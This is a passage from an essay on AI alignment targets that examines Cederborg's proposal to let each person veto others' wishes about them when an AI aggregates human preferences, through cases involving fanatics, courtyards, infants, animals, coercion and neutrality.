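Two commenters replied that developers are more likely to build an AI that follows instructions, and that this is also a better aim. One added that the people building AI would rather align it with their own goals than with everybody's. Cederborg answered that such an AI might only be a step towards one that acts for all humanity, as it is in the plan on Arbital. He could also have replied that Steve has no influence over what the person giving the instructions wants for him.

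### What a wish is about

Cederborg's rule applies only to preferences that are about somebody, and it is hard to say which those are. If a wish is about Steve only when it mentions him, a fanatic can get around the rule by asking the AI to burn all blasphemers, which mentions nobody. If a wish is about Steve whenever fulfilling it would affect him, then Ben's wish for a bench in the courtyard is about Ada and Cleo, who also have to look at it, and their wishes for the courtyard are about Ben. If all three refuse to approve each other's wishes, none of those wishes count, and the AI has no preferences on which to base a decision about the courtyard.

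A workable definition would be that a wish is about Steve if it includes wanting him to live, or be treated, in a certain way, whether it identifies him by name or by description. The system could then split a wish about a group into wishes about its members. If Cleo wants all women to cover their hair, her wish would count only for the women who approved of it.

Some wishes can't be fulfilled separately for each person. Suppose most people in a village want its streets to be silent on the Sabbath, which a single driver can prevent. If this counts as a wish about the village, the driver has one vote among many. If it counts as a wish about each villager, he can refuse, and nobody gets silence. Designers who choose between these descriptions are again deciding what is private, which the rule was meant to make unnecessary.

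Cederborg gave an example of a wish that involves no person in reply to a commenter who hoped to rescue the requirement of Pareto improvements. In ancient Egypt, an older temple was destroyed and its stones were used in a newer one, which was later destroyed too. Two men now disagree about which temple was the right one. Each believes that anyone with the power to rebuild his temple from those very stones must do so, and that an AI that doesn't is unethical. Both wishes pass Cederborg's rule. They cause little trouble in a parliament, since neither man is threatening anybody and the two can bargain. But if the AI may make only Pareto improvements, one of them will object to whatever it does with the stones. Cederborg's rule would therefore exclude Silas's and Martha's nosy wishes without making the Pareto requirement workable.

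The commenter also proposed a rival filter, which would discard any wish that someone else should suffer. A wish that Dave stop cracking his knuckles would still count. If a fanatic only liked the look of burning heretics, the AI could show him a convincing simulation. Cederborg replied that no list of bad wishes would be complete. He imagined George, who wants heretics put in whatever situation would make George feel the most regret. Suffering isn't part of this wish, and a simulation wouldn't satisfy it because it concerns what actually happens to the heretics. He also described people who can't bear the thought of an unethical AI deciding the fate of the world, and who believe that an AI that spares heretics is unethical.

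That last example is also a problem for Cederborg's own rule, because the wish appears to be about the AI, and the heretics can refuse it only if the system recognises it as a wish about them. The commenter suggested that if there were no heretics, the fanatic wouldn't object to an AI that doesn't punish them, and this could serve as a test. The commenter took it to show that the fanatic didn't care about the AI's ethics for its own sake, which Cederborg denied. The system doesn't need to settle that disagreement, because a wish that depends on how heretics are treated is about heretics, even if the fanatic thinks of it as a wish about the AI.

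Cederborg also described a version in which Steve has a say over demands that refer only to him. Taken literally, this would let a fanatic get around Steve's refusal by demanding that the AI punish Steve and his brother together, so the system would also need to split joint demands like this one.

### Harm that nobody wishes for

A person can be badly hurt by wishes that aren't about him. In the earlier example of slavery, the slave owners' wish to keep slaves is about the slaves, so the slaves can stop it from counting. But the buyers only want cheap cloth and don't care who makes it. If there are no abolitionists, the buyers' wishes still outweigh the slaves' own, and the slaves remain enslaved even though they decide which wishes about them count.

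The same applies to changes in a person's surroundings. If Ben wants the courtyard paved because he knows Ada loves the tree, his wish depends on what Ada feels, and she can refuse it. If he wants it paved so that he can park his car, his wish counts in full. People who wanted the land under Steve's house, or his village's water, could outvote him without having any view about him. This is a good reason to accept Cederborg's warning that his condition isn't sufficient. Someone in Steve's position would also need rules against certain outcomes, such as a rule that nobody may be enslaved or driven from home, however many people would benefit.

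### Concern for Steve's soul

Oscar's sister wants him burned as a heretic because she loves him and believes the fire will save his soul. Whether her wish counts as concern for his well-being depends on whose idea of well-being the system uses.

| Who judges what is good for the person | Burning Oscar to save his soul | White walls to help Ada sleep | An infant growing up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person with the wish | counts | counts | counts |
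| The person it is about | doesn't count | doesn't count | unclear |
| The designers | doesn't count, if they reject the religion | counts, if white walls help | counts |

Letting the person with the wish judge whether it counts would be disastrous, because it would readmit every fanatic who sincerely means well. It would also readmit a lot of interference from people who aren't fanatics. The choice architects in Cologne usually thought their restrictions were good for the stranger. If billions of people were mildly concerned about Ada's sleep, the rule would count all their wishes.

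If the person herself judges whether a wish is good for her, the well-being condition adds almost nothing to the approval condition, because people will usually approve of wishes they agree are good for them. If the designers judge, they need a theory of what makes a life go well, which deference was supposed to make unnecessary. Extrapolation might correct the sister's beliefs, but it wouldn't help with concern that rests on values rather than facts.

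The well-being condition makes a difference mainly when somebody would refuse other people's concern or can't give an answer at all. A liberal would want to drop it for competent adults and keep it for infants and people in comas. Ada would lose nothing important by this, since she would presumably approve of the downstairs man's wish about the paint as soon as she learned that the paint contained lead. Someone would still have to decide who counts as competent, and people have often used that decision to take control of others' lives.

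### Children, animals and minds nobody has made yet

The well-being condition gives the right result for an infant, since it counts the parents' wish that the child grow up even if nothing in the child's mind would approve of it. Older children are a harder case. A ten-year-old may refuse both the dentist and her parents' religion, and her parents may be equally sure that both are good for her.

Cederborg's rule covers only the individuals whose preferences the AI combines. If those are all living humans, the rule doesn't protect pigs, so a farmer's wish to slaughter a pig counts in full, as does an activist's wish to save it. If the designers extended the rule to animals, nearly all wishes to eat pigs would be excluded, because few of them come from concern for the pigs and it is difficult to imagine a pig approving. The designers would therefore change the lives of billions of animals by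 deciding whom the rule covers, and they would make that decision before any delegate voted.

People who don't exist yet raise the same problem, and a superintelligence could create a great many of them. In Cederborg's lesser punishment, a fanatic wants to hurt Steve by tormenting minds created for Steve to care about. That wish is about Steve, so he can refuse it. But Yudkowsky worried about people who would simply enjoy torturing minds on their own computers. Their wish isn't about any living person, so Cederborg's rule would allow it.

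The designers could extend the rule to any mind that would come to exist, and ask whether that mind would approve. This would block the torture, but it would also apply to ordinary parents. A couple's wish for a child is partly for their own sake, and the system would have to predict whether the child would approve of it. A sadist might also ask for a mind designed to approve of anything.

### Approval under pressure

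Cederborg's condition is that Steve *would* approve, which leaves open whether anybody asks him. If the system needs actual approval, other people can pressure someone to give it. Ada's landlord might refuse to renew her lease unless she approves of his wishes about her walls, and her family might refuse to speak to her. People who need money might sell their approval, as they might sell other rights.

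The rule gives some protection against this. The landlord's wish that Ada approve is a wish about Ada, so the system won't help him fulfill it unless she agrees. It also won't enforce his threat to fulfill that wish. But it doesn't stop him from making the threat himself or refusing to renew the lease.

If the system relies on predicted approval, nobody can bully Ada into giving it, but, as in the prude's case, a prediction that she would consent isn't consent. A cautious design could ignore a wish about someone based on a predicted refusal, but count one only after she had actually approved of it, in private and with the right to change her mind. Infants would still need the well-being condition.

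Pressure can also be so old that nobody notices it. Suppose a woman brought up to obey her husband approves of his wishes about what she wears. A liberal may doubt that she would approve if she had grown up elsewhere, and may want the system to extrapolate her wishes until she refuses. She may reply that obedience is part of her faith, and that the liberal is doing to her what he accuses her husband of doing. Requiring her approval doesn't settle this dispute, because the two disagree about when approval is free.

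### Whether the rule is neutral

Cederborg grants that the parliament he criticises isn't bad in any objective sense. Someone who hates all humans and wants as many as possible to suffer would see nothing wrong with it. Neither would someone who wants a powerful AI launched as soon as possible and doesn't care what kind. He addresses his argument to everyone else, and asks them to consider what an AI guided by the parliament might do to them.

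But people with more ordinary values might reject his rule too. In many communities, a daughter's marriage is the whole family's business. Her father thinks his preference is about his own family, not somebody else's life, and that she is wrong to treat the marriage as hers alone. The rule classes the father's wish as one about her and lets her refuse it, which is what a liberal would do.

There is a strong case that no filter could be neutral between the father and the liberal, because every filter must sort wishes into those that count and those that don't, and people disagree deeply about the sorting. A commenter on *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* argued that combining the values of thousands of people always requires value-laden choices, until "the nominal society is just a society of you". Cederborg agrees that there is no ready-made will of humanity for an AI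 to discover. Any procedure needs a way to settle disagreements among people who disagree about how to settle disagreements, and different procedures produce groups that want completely different things. He adds that a cleverer mind can't find the right procedure for us, because choosing one isn't a technical problem with a solution. He says that asking an AI which procedure to use is like asking it what goal it should have.

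The rule's protection of itself is not a reason to adopt it, because other rules support themselves too. If the father wants the system to count his wishes about his daughter without her approval, that is a wish about her, so she can refuse to let it count. Similarly, majority rule supports itself wherever a majority favours it, and a rule that puts one person in charge supports itself if only that person may vote on it.

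Counting every wish equally is not neutral either, because it favors people who think a daughter's marriage is everybody's business. So the lack of a neutral way to filter wishes does not justify counting them all. If every option takes a side, the designers can look for one that most people could accept for their own reasons, which is close to what Gabriel wanted from a fair procedure.

Cederborg's rule can benefit even intolerant people. Under it, neither Silas nor Martha can have the other punished. Silas might accept this because he fears Martha more than he wants her punished. Rival churches in Europe often came to tolerate each other for similar reasons, after finding that neither could be sure of winning. The father also gains, because nobody can use the system to make him give up his religion, and his daughter can still approve his wishes about her if she shares his religion.

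This argument depends on people being unsure who would prevail. A solid majority of 51 per cent has little to fear from others, so it has less reason to give up its control. The designers would also have to decide what counts as "widely acceptable". If a rule needs only a majority vote, the solid majority can reject it, and if everyone must accept it, Silas may reject it on principle. Nobody has asked a large and varied group of people whether they would give up their say over strangers in return for protection from them. The experiments in which pairs interfered less than individuals are mildly encouraging, but they didn't test this.

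Cederborg's defence is that individuals exist before anybody chooses a procedure, while the group's will doesn't, so protecting individuals doesn't override anyone who exists. The father would say his family is as real as his daughter. He could accept everything Cederborg says about humanity as a whole and still hold that some smaller groups have a claim on their members.

The rule has at least one advantage over asking what the father would want on reflection. Cederborg warns against adjusting the method of extrapolation until fanatics' extrapolated wishes are harmless, because this could have unforeseen side effects. He would rather extrapolate the fanatic's wishes without such adjustments, find that the fanatic still wants Steve punished, and give Steve a say. In the father's case, the system would record that he still objects to his daughter's choice and let her make it anyway.
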